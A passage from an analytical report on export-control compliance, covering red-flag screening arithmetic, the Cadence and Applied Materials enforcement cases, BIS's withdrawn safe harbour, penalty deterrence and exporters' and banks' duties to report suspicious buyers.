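BIS advises sellers to get an end-use certification from customers who will resell or re-export, and to keep copies of all documents and communications. The signature alone proves little, since a buyer who plans to divert the goods will probably sign. Details about the end use are more useful, because a real packaging firm can say which machine needs the pump and what pressure it has to reach, and an engineer can judge whether the answer makes sense.

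### How many alarms are real

Most flagged orders will be honest if diversions are rare. In an invented example, a manufacturer receives 20,000 orders a year, 10 of which are diversions. Its screening flags 70 percent of the diversions and 3 percent of the honest orders, which comes to 7 diversions and about 600 honest orders. Only about 1.2 percent of the flagged orders are diversions.

The general formula is:

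share of alarms that are real = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, the share of all orders that are diversions. The screening flags a share s of diversions and a share f of honest orders. In the example, b is 0.0005, s is 0.7 and f is 0.03.

About one in 87 flagged orders was a diversion, compared with one in 2,000 of all orders, so the flags are still informative. The share among flagged orders is low because diversions were so rare. Flagging all ten diversions would raise it only to 1.6 percent, while cutting false alarms from 3 percent of honest orders to 1 percent would raise it to 3.4 percent. But a company shouldn't choose its screening on this share alone, because the first improvement would catch the three missed diversions and the second would not.

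Now suppose staff review each flagged order, clearing 95 percent of the false alarms and keeping six of the seven real diversions. That leaves about 30 honest orders and six diversions, so about 17 percent of the remaining alarms are real. The company can investigate 36 orders properly, but it has let four of the ten diversions through. The screening never flagged three of them, and staff cleared the other by mistake.

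The second look will work this well only if it uses new information, such as ownership records or a conversation with the buyer. Running the same names through another program would mostly repeat the first program's mistakes. A buyer with a well-prepared cover story may pass both checks.

These numbers help explain why BIS tells exporters to inquire about a red flag before deciding whether to go ahead. Turning away every flagged order would mean losing 600 honest sales to stop seven diversions. A 1.2 percent chance of diversion is also far below the "high probability" in the US definition of knowledge.

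Some flags are much stronger than this average. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a question about uranium hexafluoride comes up in one diversion in 20 but only one honest order in 10,000. At the same base rate, about a fifth of the orders with that question would be diversions, even before any further review. The share would be far lower for orders with vague delivery dates, which are common in honest trade.

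### Staffing and small firms

The workload depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms. If a first look takes half an hour, the manufacturer's 607 alarms take about 38 working days. If each of the 36 remaining orders then takes a full day, the total is 74 days, or roughly a third of one person's year. If the manufacturer added a flag for resellers and its screening then stopped 10 percent of honest orders instead of 3 percent, the first looks alone would take about 125 days, and staff would be under pressure to rush them.

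A small firm with 200 orders a year and the same rates would get about six false alarms a year and a real one every fourteen years. Six alarms a year don't justify hiring a compliance officer, so the work probably falls to someone in sales or finance. That person might see two or three real diversions in a career, and would learn from experience that red flags are usually false alarms.

But the base rate of diversion varies between firms. A small maker of corrosion-resistant alloys probably attracts far more buyers seeking materials for weapons than a large furniture exporter does. If one in 200 of its orders were a diversion, about one in ten alarms from the same screening would be real. Such specialist firms have the most to gain from screening, but many are too small to do it well.

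Shagina, a speaker at a 2025 panel, made a similar point about trade with Russia, saying that enforcement was lagging partly because small and medium-sized firms were so involved in that trade and were "much more ill-equipped to understand due diligence" (*Smaller Firms Still Surprisingly Naive About Export Compliance Obligations, Panel Says*, Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Another speaker, Paes, gave advice that a small firm can follow at almost no cost. Paes advised caution whenever an unknown customer suddenly places a very large order, even if the sale looks legal, because the firm's reputation could suffer later.

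### What is known about costs and accuracy

Most exporters in the 2009 British survey put their compliance costs at 1 to 10 percent of revenue. For a company with sales of £5 million, that is between £50,000, which might pay for one employee and some software, and £500,000, which might pay for a small department.

The Arms Control Association article uses these costs to illustrate the overall burden of running a compliance programme, including software and training, so they cover much more than screening orders. A tenth of revenue would wipe out the profits of many manufacturers, so some firms may also have counted lost sales or licensing delays. The figures are also too old to reflect most of the current red flags. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a more recent survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, received 31 substantive responses from US technology exporters,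 but it asked about licence reviews.

BIS gives no false-alarm rate for its red flags, and the British results quoted in the article concern cost, not accuracy. The 3 percent in the worked example could therefore be far too high or too low for a particular company. A company can measure its own false-alarm rate fairly easily if it logs every flagged order and what became of it. It can't measure the share of diversions it catches this way, because it may never hear about the ones it missed. The base rate is uncertain for the same reason.

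Companies may also get less help with these judgements than they used to. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. Large exporters can hire lawyers and consultants instead, but a firm that gets six alarms a year probably won't.

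## Resolving a red flag, and what happens to firms that do not

When a US exporter notices a red flag, it has to find out whether there is an innocent explanation by asking questions, checking the answers and recording what it learned. It should hold the shipment while it does this, because BIS can treat shipping despite an unresolved flag as conscious disregard of known facts. It can then ship the goods, turn down the order or apply to BIS for a licence.

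### Asking, checking and deciding

An exporter can start by asking the customer, but the customer is the party in doubt, so the exporter needs to check the answer against another source. BIS described this step in detail in 2004, in draft guidance that it never adopted. It suggested searching public information and consulting official sources, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's records of which nuclear plants it inspects. BIS expected more from a manufacturer selling custom equipment to an industry it knew well than from a distributor of off-the-shelf parts.

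An explanation is adequate if it accounts for the particular oddity and the evidence supports it. In BIS's example, a customer suddenly changes its delivery instructions, and the exporter could resolve the flag by establishing that a fire had recently damaged the original site. In the case of the thirty vacuum pumps, the food-packaging firm might say it is building a second plant. That would explain the quantity, but the seller should still ask where the plant is and which machines need the pumps. A signed promise that the pumps aren't for weapons would not explain the quantity.

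A useful record of the inquiry includes the flag, the questions, the evidence and the name of whoever made the decision. The next employee to handle an order from that customer will need it, and an investigator might too, possibly much later. A US settlement in 2025, for example, relied partly on a sales office's letters from 2014.

If the exporter is still worried, it can refuse the order or submit the facts to BIS, normally in a licence application. Refusing is quicker, though the buyer can then try another supplier. Applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. Applying is a realistic option for a doubtful buyer, but much less so for a listed one. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List, all for unusual situations such as winding down operations in a sanctioned country.

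### Self-blinding inside a large company

BIS's warning against self-blinding applies most easily to a company that tells its sales staff not to discuss end uses. A large company can also blind itself by leaving information where nobody responsible for compliance will see it. In the 2004 draft, BIS said that failing to set up procedures for getting such information to senior officials could count as self-blinding.

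Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, objected that knowledge is a human concept that fits a multinational badly. In its letter, published in BIS's *Record of Comments*, Sun said that companies collect facts about customers at many points, often for marketing or other purposes unrelated to a sale. Connecting those facts could involve thousands of employees in 90 or more countries, and for a cheap item the work could cost more than the sale was worth. This is a good argument for products like computer cables, but it is much weaker for a customer that spends millions of dollars and deals with the same sales team for years.

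### Cadence Design Systems

Cadence, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing computer chips. Its Chinese subsidiary had supplied a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC) since 2002. CSCC was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American parts in its TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believed were helping nuclear weapons work. Over the next five years or so, the subsidiary made 56 unlicensed sales and loans to CSCC, worth about $45.3 million, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*.

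Some of the sales staff knew about the connection before the listing. In June 2014 a sales representative requested training invitations for seven people from CSCC, and the subsidiary addressed all seven letters to the university's computer school. The customer database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, which did not exist, though there was a 54 Deya Road on the university's campus.

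On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer warned staff in both countries by email that sales to the university would now need licences, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In October 2019, one employee told another to recall a weekly email and resend it without its reference to the People's Liberation Army. Cadence admitted that employees in China had hidden the real destination from other staff, including compliance staff, or had failed to disclose it.

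Managers outside the Chinese subsidiary also had clues, so concealment in China explains only part of the failure. In August 2016 Cadence's Asia-Pacific vice president complained that the company was losing business by withholding hardware from CSCC over a late payment. He described CSCC as a chip designer for TianHe, the supercomputers that had put the university on the Entity List. When he mentioned the connection again in 2017, a senior vice president replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs." According to BIS, technicians also visited the site, and one described it as a "military based campus".

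The finance department came across a different warning sign in April 2020, when a credit manager reported that Cadence had reviewed CSCC's credit since 2011 without ever obtaining any financial information. There was also almost nothing about CSCC online in English or Chinese. An export compliance officer would probably have seen a customer with no visible business background as a red flag, but the finance vice president treated it as a question of whether CSCC would pay and suggested relying on its payment history. Cadence's subsidiary then exported another $15.6 million of goods to CSCC.

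Cadence had asked about the end user once, in January 2019, when it requested a letter from CSCC confirming that no prohibited end user was involved. BIS counts the request as additional due diligence, but it was a poor check because the assurance came from the customer being checked, and Cadence's own technicians could have contradicted it. The exports continued for another 20 months.

In September 2020 Cadence's US lawyers began checking customers more closely because BIS had changed its rule on military end uses. They found the links to the university and stopped sales to CSCC. Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that one employee called "the same customer". Moving the software and designs to Phytium was a further violation, because exporters may not deal in items they know were exported unlawfully. The Commerce Department subpoenaed Cadence's records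 in February 2021, according to the news story *Top US Chip Design Software Maker Fined $140 Mil*. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March, about a week before BIS put Phytium on the Entity List.

In July 2025 BIS imposed a $95.3 million penalty on Cadence, which also agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties. BIS and the Justice Department each credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the total was a little over $140 million. Cadence had not voluntarily disclosed the violations, and the Justice Department gave it only partial credit for cooperating.

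Most of BIS's charges alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" who the end user was. The law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action for 'Reason to Know'*, sees this as a response to members of Congress who criticised BIS in late 2024 for not using its full definition of knowledge. But the case doesn't show how far that definition reaches, since Cadence also admitted to the Justice Department that it knew CSCC was an alias. A case where the only red flags were a non-existent address and a failed credit check would be a harder test.

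### Applied Materials

In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, a California maker of chipmaking equipment, $252.5 million over sales to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The sales were of ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. BIS had sent Applied Materials an "is informed" notice about SMIC on 25 September 2020, so the company didn't need red flags to recognise SMIC as a restricted customer. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Between 2020 and 2022, Applied Materials applied for over 100 licences for shipments to SMIC and its subsidiaries.

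The company's trade compliance group thought it had found a way to ship some machines without a licence. Workers in Massachusetts would partly build each machine and send it, with the remaining parts, to a subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish and test it, then ship it to China. The group reasoned that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products that US export rules didn't cover. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* explains that this test comes from customs law and appears nowhere in the export regulations. BIS considered the machines American because production had begun in the United States and virtually all the parts had come from there.

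The company's screening software correctly blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually released the ones that met a checklist based on the wrong test. BIS attributes the violations to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations. It charged the company under provisions that don't require knowledge of a violation, whereas most of the charges against Cadence required it.

Applied Materials therefore misread the law rather than missed red flags. It is less clear how innocent the misreading was, because BIS's wording comes from a negotiated settlement and the company had a strong motive to read the law as it did. Losing SMIC's implanter orders would have cost it $112 million to $150 million a year. The day after the notice arrived, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and settled, so no court ruled on BIS's interpretation. According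 to TrendForce, a trade publication relaying a Reuters report, the company said that the Justice Department and the securities regulator had closed their own investigations without taking action.

BIS gives written opinions on how its rules apply. If the company had asked for one on the Korean plan before the first completed shipment in March 2021, it might have avoided all 54 unlicensed shipments. The delay would have been expensive, though, because SMIC was already talking to the company's foreign competitors.

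### The safe harbour BIS withdrew

An exporter that looks into a red flag and then ships can't be sure that BIS will agree it did enough. The safe harbour that BIS proposed in 2004 would have let exporters find out before shipping, by reporting how they had resolved the flags. BIS could then have agreed, asked for more evidence, required a licence or taken more time. The exporter could not have treated silence as approval, or applied for a licence for the same deal while BIS was considering the report.

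The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of trade associations, said in its comments to BIS that exporters had wanted relief for cheap goods sold in large volumes. They wanted a company that had screened the customer's name and country to be protected unless it actually knew of a problem, without having to report anything. Sun and the technology trade association AeA also asked for a safe harbour without reporting. BIS instead offered protection for one deal at a time, with a wait for each.

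The safe harbour came with the reasonable-person, "more likely than not" definition of knowledge, which BIS called a clarification. BIS received 18 comments, and according to its summary in the Federal Register (2006), the most frequent complaint about the definition was that it changed the substance of the law. Lawyers for the software company Computer Associates argued that the definition would reduce knowledge to negligence. The Semiconductor Industry Association said the new standard was close to flipping a coin. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government, also disagreed that the change was a clarification. Its *Advocacy Urges Commerce to Analyze Impacts on Small Exporters* (2004) warned that small businesses could become liable for sales that would not have made them liable before.

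The critics seem right about the definition. BIS had defended it by pointing to how companies already behaved. Careful companies may have behaved that way, but their practice did not show what the law required of everyone else.

The safe harbour also had practical problems. The Industry Coalition pointed out that a company with serious doubts about a deal could not use it, so it would protect only companies that hardly needed protection. If BIS warned a company about a buyer, the proposal did not require it to warn the company's competitors, who could go on selling. An exporter could also get an answer by applying for a licence, which the coalition said ordinarily took 60 to 90 days. The SBA Office of Advocacy asked BIS to consider a 30-day limit and to let exporters apply for a licence at the same time. Those changes would have reduced the delay but not addressed the coalition's other objections.

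BIS withdrew the whole proposal in October 2006, concluding that it would neither clarify exporters' responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective. The export lawyer Burns (2006), in *BIS Admits That Safe Harbor Was a Shipwreck*, read the withdrawal notice as a near-admission that BIS would have taken longer to resolve red flags than to process licences. That reading goes a little too far, since BIS was summarising commenters' views, but BIS didn't dispute the point.

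The commenters on BIS's list were companies, trade groups, lawyers, individuals and the SBA office, with no arms-control organisation among them. BIS therefore heard a lot about the burden on exporters, and probably very little from people who might have welcomed a stricter definition.

### When a fine deters

Announcing the Cadence settlement, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that companies should face penalties strong enough to deter future wrongdoing. A simple model shows how likely a fine has to be to do that. Suppose an order is worth V, the profit margin is m, and the fine is twice the order's value. The firm earns mV from the sale, and has a probability p of paying 2V. If it cares only about profit, it is deterred when:

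p × 2V > m × V, or p > m/2

At a 20 percent margin, the chance of a fine has to exceed 10 percent before such sales lose money on average. On a $1 million order, for example, the firm earns $200,000 and risks a $2 million fine, so it breaks even if one such sale in ten leads to a fine. The threshold is higher for very profitable products. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so its margin can approach 100 percent and the threshold 50 percent.

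BIS fined Applied Materials twice the transaction value, which it cited as the maximum. Small orders can carry a proportionally larger fine. The Export Control Reform Act, as passed in 2018, set the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 or twice the value, whichever is greater. A $30,000 order could therefore bring a fine of ten times its value, which lowers the threshold to 2 percent at the same margin. Congress may also raise the maximum. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) mentions pending legislation that could increase fines. If the maximum became four times the value, the threshold for the $1 million order would fall to 5 percent.

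The model assumes that every fine is the maximum, which favors the government. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 53 administrative cases with civil penalties of about $108 million. If that total includes the full Cadence penalty, the other 52 cases averaged about $245,000 each. Fines can also come long after the violation. Cadence settled almost ten years after the first export in BIS's charges. If a firm discounts future costs at 8 percent a year, a fine ten years away counts for less than half its face value, and the 10 percent threshold rises to about 22 percent.

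The model also assumes the firm knows that the sale is forbidden. In the earlier screening example, only six of the 36 orders that still looked suspicious after review were real diversions. Suppose the firm shipped one of these orders without investigating further, and could be fined only if the order was a diversion. The expected fine would be a sixth as large, so even the maximum fine would deter the firm only if the chance of punishment for a real diversion exceeded 60 percent. Fines alone therefore give the firm little reason to turn away a doubtful order. They give it more reason to investigate, since a day of staff time costs far less than a lost profit of $200,000.

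The model leaves out some penalties, including prison. BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions and 2,668 months of prison sentences in the 2025 fiscal year. These totals include people who smuggled guns and drugs, so they are a poor guide to the risk for a sales manager at an established manufacturer. But the defendants in the Super Micro server case, who include a co-founder of the company, face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

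Losing the right to export could cost a company far more than a fine. Applied Materials' fine came to roughly 1 percent of its 2022 revenue of $25.8 billion. About 90 percent of that revenue came from outside the United States, so the three-year export ban that BIS also imposed would have threatened much of the company's business if enforced. BIS suspended the ban on condition that the company paid the fine and completed two audits. Reputational damage is harder to estimate, but it could matter a great deal to a supplier that depends on a few large customers.

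Salespeople face different incentives from the company that pays the fine. Cadence's sales staff in China earned commissions for meeting quotas. *Top US Chip Design Software Maker Fined $140 Mil* reports that several employees of the Chinese subsidiary later lost their jobs over the sales. At Applied Materials, the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work for the company, BIS says. A salesperson may well expect to collect the commission and move to another employer before anyone investigates.

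## Reporting a suspicious buyer

If a buyer claiming to be a food packager asks an Ohio pump maker about uranium hexafluoride, the company can turn the order down, and US export law generally requires nothing more. But the buyer can send the same question to another manufacturer the next morning, and neither that manufacturer nor BIS will have any warning unless the first company tells someone.

Refusing to sell is different from reporting. Cadence stopped selling to CSCC in 2020 but did not voluntarily tell the authorities about its earlier sales. A company can report in two ways. It can admit its own violations, which US lawyers call voluntary self-disclosure, or it can send in a tip about someone else, such as a buyer it refused or a competitor that accepted the order.

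The two kinds of report can overlap. If the Ohio company had sold the same buyer ten pumps last year, it would have to disclose those sales to give BIS a full account of the buyer.

### The European duty to notify

Article 4 of the EU regulation requires exporters to report suspicious orders, but the duty is narrower than it first appears. It applies to an exporter who is aware that unlisted items "which he proposes to export" are for a forbidden use, according to the text reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* (2016). An exporter who has refused the order no longer proposes to export the items, so on a natural reading the Rotterdam pump maker must notify the Dutch authorities only if it still wants the sale. Britain's version of the rule has the same phrase. A cautious company would notify the authorities even after refusing, since it might have become aware of the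 weapons use before it withdrew.

If the authority responds to a notification by requiring a licence, it must tell its own customs officers and normally also give the other member states and the Commission details of the items and end users. A notification in Rotterdam can therefore warn officials in Italy about the same buyer. American exporters complained in 2004 that BIS might warn one company about a buyer while its competitors kept selling to it. The EU procedure at least partly addresses this problem.

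Similar duties apply to exporters of surveillance equipment, to brokers who arrange sales between countries outside the EU, and to companies that provide technical help such as repairs or training. For brokers and providers of technical help, the EU-wide duty covers only items on the control list, though member states can extend their controls to unlisted goods. The regulation does not count transport, finance, insurance or advertising as brokering, so the freight forwarder in the Finnish frequency converter case would have had no duty to notify as a broker.

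Some countries go further. According to the Irish Statute Book, an exporter in Ireland must notify the authorities of a suspicion as well as actual awareness at least 60 days before the export, and failing to do so is an offence. An exporter may well decide that a small, doubtful order isn't worth a two-month wait, and if it drops the order, it apparently has nothing left to report.

### What US exporters have to report

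A US exporter that declines a suspicious order for dual-use goods generally has no duty to tell anyone about it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of violations* (2011), a person "may notify" BIS, but does not have to, on learning that a violation "has occurred or may occur".

There are exceptions, mostly outside the dual-use rules. Under the State Department's arms regulations, anyone who knows, or has reason to know, of a sale of US arms to an embargoed country such as China or Iran, even a proposed one, must inform the department immediately. An American company that rejects a transaction because sanctions forbid it must report the transaction to the Treasury within ten business days. That includes sales of goods, although an emailed question about price may not count as a transaction.

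BIS requires companies to report requests to join a foreign boycott that the US government doesn't support, chiefly the Arab League's boycott of Israel, even if they refuse. *Export Enforcement*, BIS's review of its work in 2024, describes how the agency publishes a list of companies that make such requests, so that exporters can recognise them. An American pump maker must tell BIS if a customer asks it to certify that a pump contains no Israeli parts, but not if the customer asks whether the pump can handle uranium hexafluoride. There may be historical reasons for this difference, but it is hard to justify by how dangerous the two requests are.

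The November 2026 chip rule added a more routine reporting duty. Exporters can send advanced chips without a licence to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but only if they file reports. These reports cover sales the exporter considers legitimate, so officials get a record of where chips went even when nobody is suspicious.

### Banks

US banks have a much broader duty to report. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal funds or is designed to evade the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose if it can find no reasonable explanation. Suspicion is a far lower threshold than the "high probability" in the export rules. The bank normally has 30 days to file the report with the Financial Crimes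 Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. It must not tell the customer about the report, and federal law protects it if the customer sues.

Bank reports can reveal diversions that the seller missed, as the Swedish valve case showed. But a bank sees only a payment and perhaps an invoice for "industrial equipment", and has no engineer to judge whether an order for thirty vacuum pumps makes sense. Since 2022, FinCEN and BIS have tried to help by publishing warning signs and asking banks to put a common search term in reports about export controls.

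Financial institutions file few reports about export controls. In a 2023 analysis, FinCEN examined 333 reports of suspected evasion of export controls on Russia, filed between June 2022 and July 2023 and covering nearly $1 billion in transactions. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in total in the 2023 fiscal year, so fewer than one in 10,000 were in this group. The true share for export controls must be higher, because the analysis covered only Russia and some banks will have reported such cases without using the term FinCEN searched for. Even so, almost all reports from banks concern other things, mainly fraud and money laundering.

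### Sending BIS a tip

Anyone can report a possible violation to BIS through an online form or a telephone hotline. According to BIS's *Confidential Enforcement Lead/Tip Form*, the agency keeps tipsters' names confidential from the public under the Export Control Reform Act, and the information is generally exempt from release under freedom-of-information law. Tipsters can also ask BIS to limit who sees their names inside the agency, or they can stay anonymous. BIS cannot contact an anonymous tipster with follow-up questions, and it warns that it may not be able to investigate an anonymous tip properly if the tip lacks detail.

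In April 2023, BIS said it would give a company credit for reporting another company if the tip led to an enforcement action. The credit would count in the reporting company's favour if it ever faced a penalty itself, even over unrelated conduct. Crowell & Moring's *New U.S. Department of Commerce Policy Further Incentivizes Disclosures* (2023) explains that BIS would treat such a tip as "exceptional cooperation". BIS added its policy on disclosures about others to the regulations in September 2024, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Enhances Its Enforcement Discretion, Revamps Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process, Abolishes Penalty Caps*.

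The credit works like insurance, so it is worth most to a large exporter that handles thousands of shipments and expects to make a mistake eventually. A small firm that doesn't expect to be investigated gains almost nothing from it. The credit also depends on BIS taking action against someone, so a useful tip may earn none if the buyer is a foreign shell company that disappears after the refusal. A company that wants the credit presumably has to give its name.

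### Admitting one's own violation

Since 2022, BIS has handled minor and significant violations separately, to encourage companies to disclose serious violations without overwhelming its agents with trivial ones. A company can submit minor or technical violations together once a quarter, with a short account. For a significant violation, BIS asks the company to notify its investigators as soon as possible and then review all the transactions where it suspects violations. Companies that are unsure whether a violation is significant should use the procedure for significant ones.

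Under a 2023 policy change, if a company finds a significant violation and deliberately decides not to disclose it, BIS can also treat that decision as an aggravating factor when it sets the penalty. ArentFox Schiff complained in *More Stick Than Carrot for "Significant" Export Violations* that this took the "voluntary" out of voluntary disclosure. That seems overstated, because a company that stays silent and is never caught faces no penalty, but the policy does put pressure on companies to disclose. At the time of the change, BIS had seen no material change in the number of disclosures since the 2022 reform, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*.

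A disclosure to BIS doesn't settle a company's criminal liability, which the Justice Department handles. In March 2026 the department issued its first self-disclosure policy covering all its divisions. *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026) explains that the National Security Division had been less lenient than the rest because it regarded export and sanctions offences as uniquely serious. Under the division's old policy, a company that disclosed, cooperated and fixed the problem could usually expect a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to bring charges if the company meets certain conditions. Now it can usually expect prosecutors to drop the matter altogether (a "declination"), which Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* calls a materially better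 result.

The German engineering company Bosch was the first to benefit in an export case. The Justice Department declined to prosecute it in June 2026, and BIS, which had alleged 109 violations, halved the company's penalty to $36 million, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Extreme Networks got a less favorable outcome that October, after selling networking equipment and services to a Russian weapons manufacturer. Because it disclosed the sales only when press coverage was imminent, it got a non-prosecution agreement and paid about $976,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026).

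Whether disclosure pays depends on how likely the company is to be caught. Suppose the full penalty is F and disclosure reduces it by a share d. A company that discloses pays (1 − d)F for certain. If it stays silent, it has a probability q of paying F, plus a criminal penalty C that disclosure would have avoided. Disclosure is cheaper when:

q × (F + C) > (1 − d) × F

Bosch's discount was 50 percent, so its full penalty would have been about $72 million. If a company in its position cared only about money and faced no criminal penalty, it would disclose only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 50 percent. If silence also risked a criminal penalty of another $72 million, the threshold would fall to 25 percent. The Justice Department's promise can therefore matter as much as BIS's discount. The threshold is lower still for executives who fear prison, or for a company that thinks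 one of its employees might report it.

Disclosure doesn't guarantee that BIS will waive its penalty. TE Connectivity, which makes electrical connectors, paid $5.8 million after disclosing shipments of low-level items to parties tied to Chinese military electronics programmes. Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories, paid $1.5 million when the maximum was over $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if the government penalises disclosures more aggressively, companies may prefer to deal with problems internally.

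Outsiders can't easily tell how well any of this works. In its review of 2024, BIS reports more than 1,440 end-use checks and lists arrests and fines, but gives no count of the tips or self-disclosures it received.

### Rewards for insiders

Employees who report export violations have had much less reason to expect a reward when the conduct broke only export rules. In its 2023 policy, BIS noted that FinCEN and the Justice Department might pay for tips about conduct that also broke sanctions law, according to Venable's *New Carrot, New Stick* (2023).

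The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a reward programme at BIS. The bill would amend the general export control law, and its rewards would not be limited to chips. Under the House version, a person whose original information led to a collected fine of more than $1 million would receive 10 to 30 percent of it, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Foreign citizens could qualify, which matters because many people who see a diversion work abroad. Employees could also sue employers who retaliated against them.

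The Senate took up an amended version on 20 May 2026 and passed it unanimously, as announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The bill was pending in the House in June, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (whistleblower.law, 2026), an article by a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless both chambers pass the same text before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

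A qualifying tipster would have received a reward of between $25 million and $76 million on BIS's $252.5 million fine against Applied Materials. But most BIS fines are far below $1 million, so a tipster would typically receive nothing.

The bill would also do little for the Ohio pump maker. Its sales engineer refused an order from a foreign trading company, so there may be no violation to fine, and BIS would struggle to collect from a shell company abroad anyway. Rewards on this model attract people inside a company that is breaking the law, such as an employee at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary, who could have received a large sum. Someone at an honest supplier who notices an odd inquiry needs a different reason to report it.

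### Why honest companies stay silent

Companies often worry that a tip will lead investigators to examine them too. A firm that has only refused an order has little to fear, but a sales manager may not know whether a colleague supplied the same buyer three years ago. The company has to search its own records first, and if it finds a problem, it has to decide whether to disclose that too. BIS's credits reduce the consequences of finding a problem but don't eliminate them.

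A useful tip can also contain information a company would rather keep private, such as prices, technical specifications and the names of other customers. As written, BIS's confidentiality rules address this fairly well, and the company can leave out the prices. The rules do less to keep the buyer from suspecting the company. If a buyer tells only one supplier about a new plant and officials visit the plant a month later, the buyer can guess who called them.

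Companies also don't want to lose a good customer over a false alarm. In the earlier screening example, a firm that reported every order still in doubt after review would inform on five honest customers for every real diverter. It might reasonably prefer to question the buyers further or quietly drop the orders.

Governments have tried to make reporting easier through outreach schemes such as Project Guardian in the United States and Project Alpha in Britain. These can reassure a nervous company, but the company still bears the burden of a tip, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

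### The argument over a general duty

The best reason to require reports is that officials can combine them. In the screening example, a single supplier's flag was right only 1.2 percent of the time. Suppose, still with the invented figures, that a buyer approaches three suppliers, each of which flags 70 percent of diverters and 3 percent of honest buyers. If the suppliers' judgements are independent, all three will flag a diverter about 34 percent of the time (0.7³) and an honest buyer about 0.003 percent of the time (0.03³). At the same base rate of one in 2,000, a buyer flagged by all three is a diverter with a probability of:

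(0.0005 × 0.343) / (0.0005 × 0.343 + 0.9995 × 0.000027) ≈ 86 percent

The judgements wouldn't really be independent, because an honest reseller with no website will look odd to every supplier, so the true figure would be lower. But the improvement is so large that much of it should remain. Each supplier sees only the inquiry it receives, and competitors can't freely share customer lists, so somebody has to collect the reports centrally. Under a voluntary system, two of the three suppliers might not report.

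A duty to report would also solve the problem of offending customers, since a company could say it was required to report them. Careful firms would no longer be the only ones paying for the work.

The usual objection is that companies would report everything to protect themselves, and banking gives good reason to worry about this. The economist Előd Takáts, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), modelled what happens when a government can punish a bank for failing to report but can't tell whether the reports it receives were worth sending. As the fines rise, banks report transactions they consider less and less suspicious, and the government can end up with less information because the important reports are lost among the rest. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and even charging banks a fee for each report.

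The 19 institutions in a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, had filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in a year. At the institutions that tracked follow-up from law enforcement, a median of 4 percent of reports led to any. The group had an interest in making the burden look pointless, and follow-up is an incomplete measure of a report's usefulness, because investigators also search old reports when a name comes up in a new case. Still, regulators seem to accept part of the complaint about the burden. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks they need not document every decision not to file a report.

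A reporting duty for exporters could easily have the same result. If 1,000 manufacturers like the one in the screening example reported every flag, officials would receive 607,000 reports a year, of which 7,000 would be about real diversions. If the companies reviewed their flags first and reported only those that still looked suspicious, officials would receive 36,000 reports, 6,000 of them about real diversions. Officials would prefer the reviewed reports, but a company that could be fined for missing a diversion, and not for sending a useless report, would be tempted to skip the review and report every flag.

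A narrow duty to report looks more promising than a general one. The United States could require exporters to report any order that they know, in the existing legal sense, is for a weapons programme, even if they have refused the sale. The State Department already requires something close to this for arms. The EU could do the same by extending Article 4 to orders that exporters have refused. Few businesses applied in 2003 for the US licences that such knowledge can trigger, so the number of reports would probably be manageable, though refused orders would add to it. The duty would clearly cover the question about uranium hexafluoride, but not an order for an odd quantity of pumps.

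A duty to report only what a company knows would lose much of the benefit of combining weak suspicions, because reporting those would remain voluntary. It would also give companies another reason not to ask questions. Legislators could make voluntary reporting easier by protecting exporters from customers' lawsuits over honest tips, as they already protect banks.

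## How governments run outreach to suppliers

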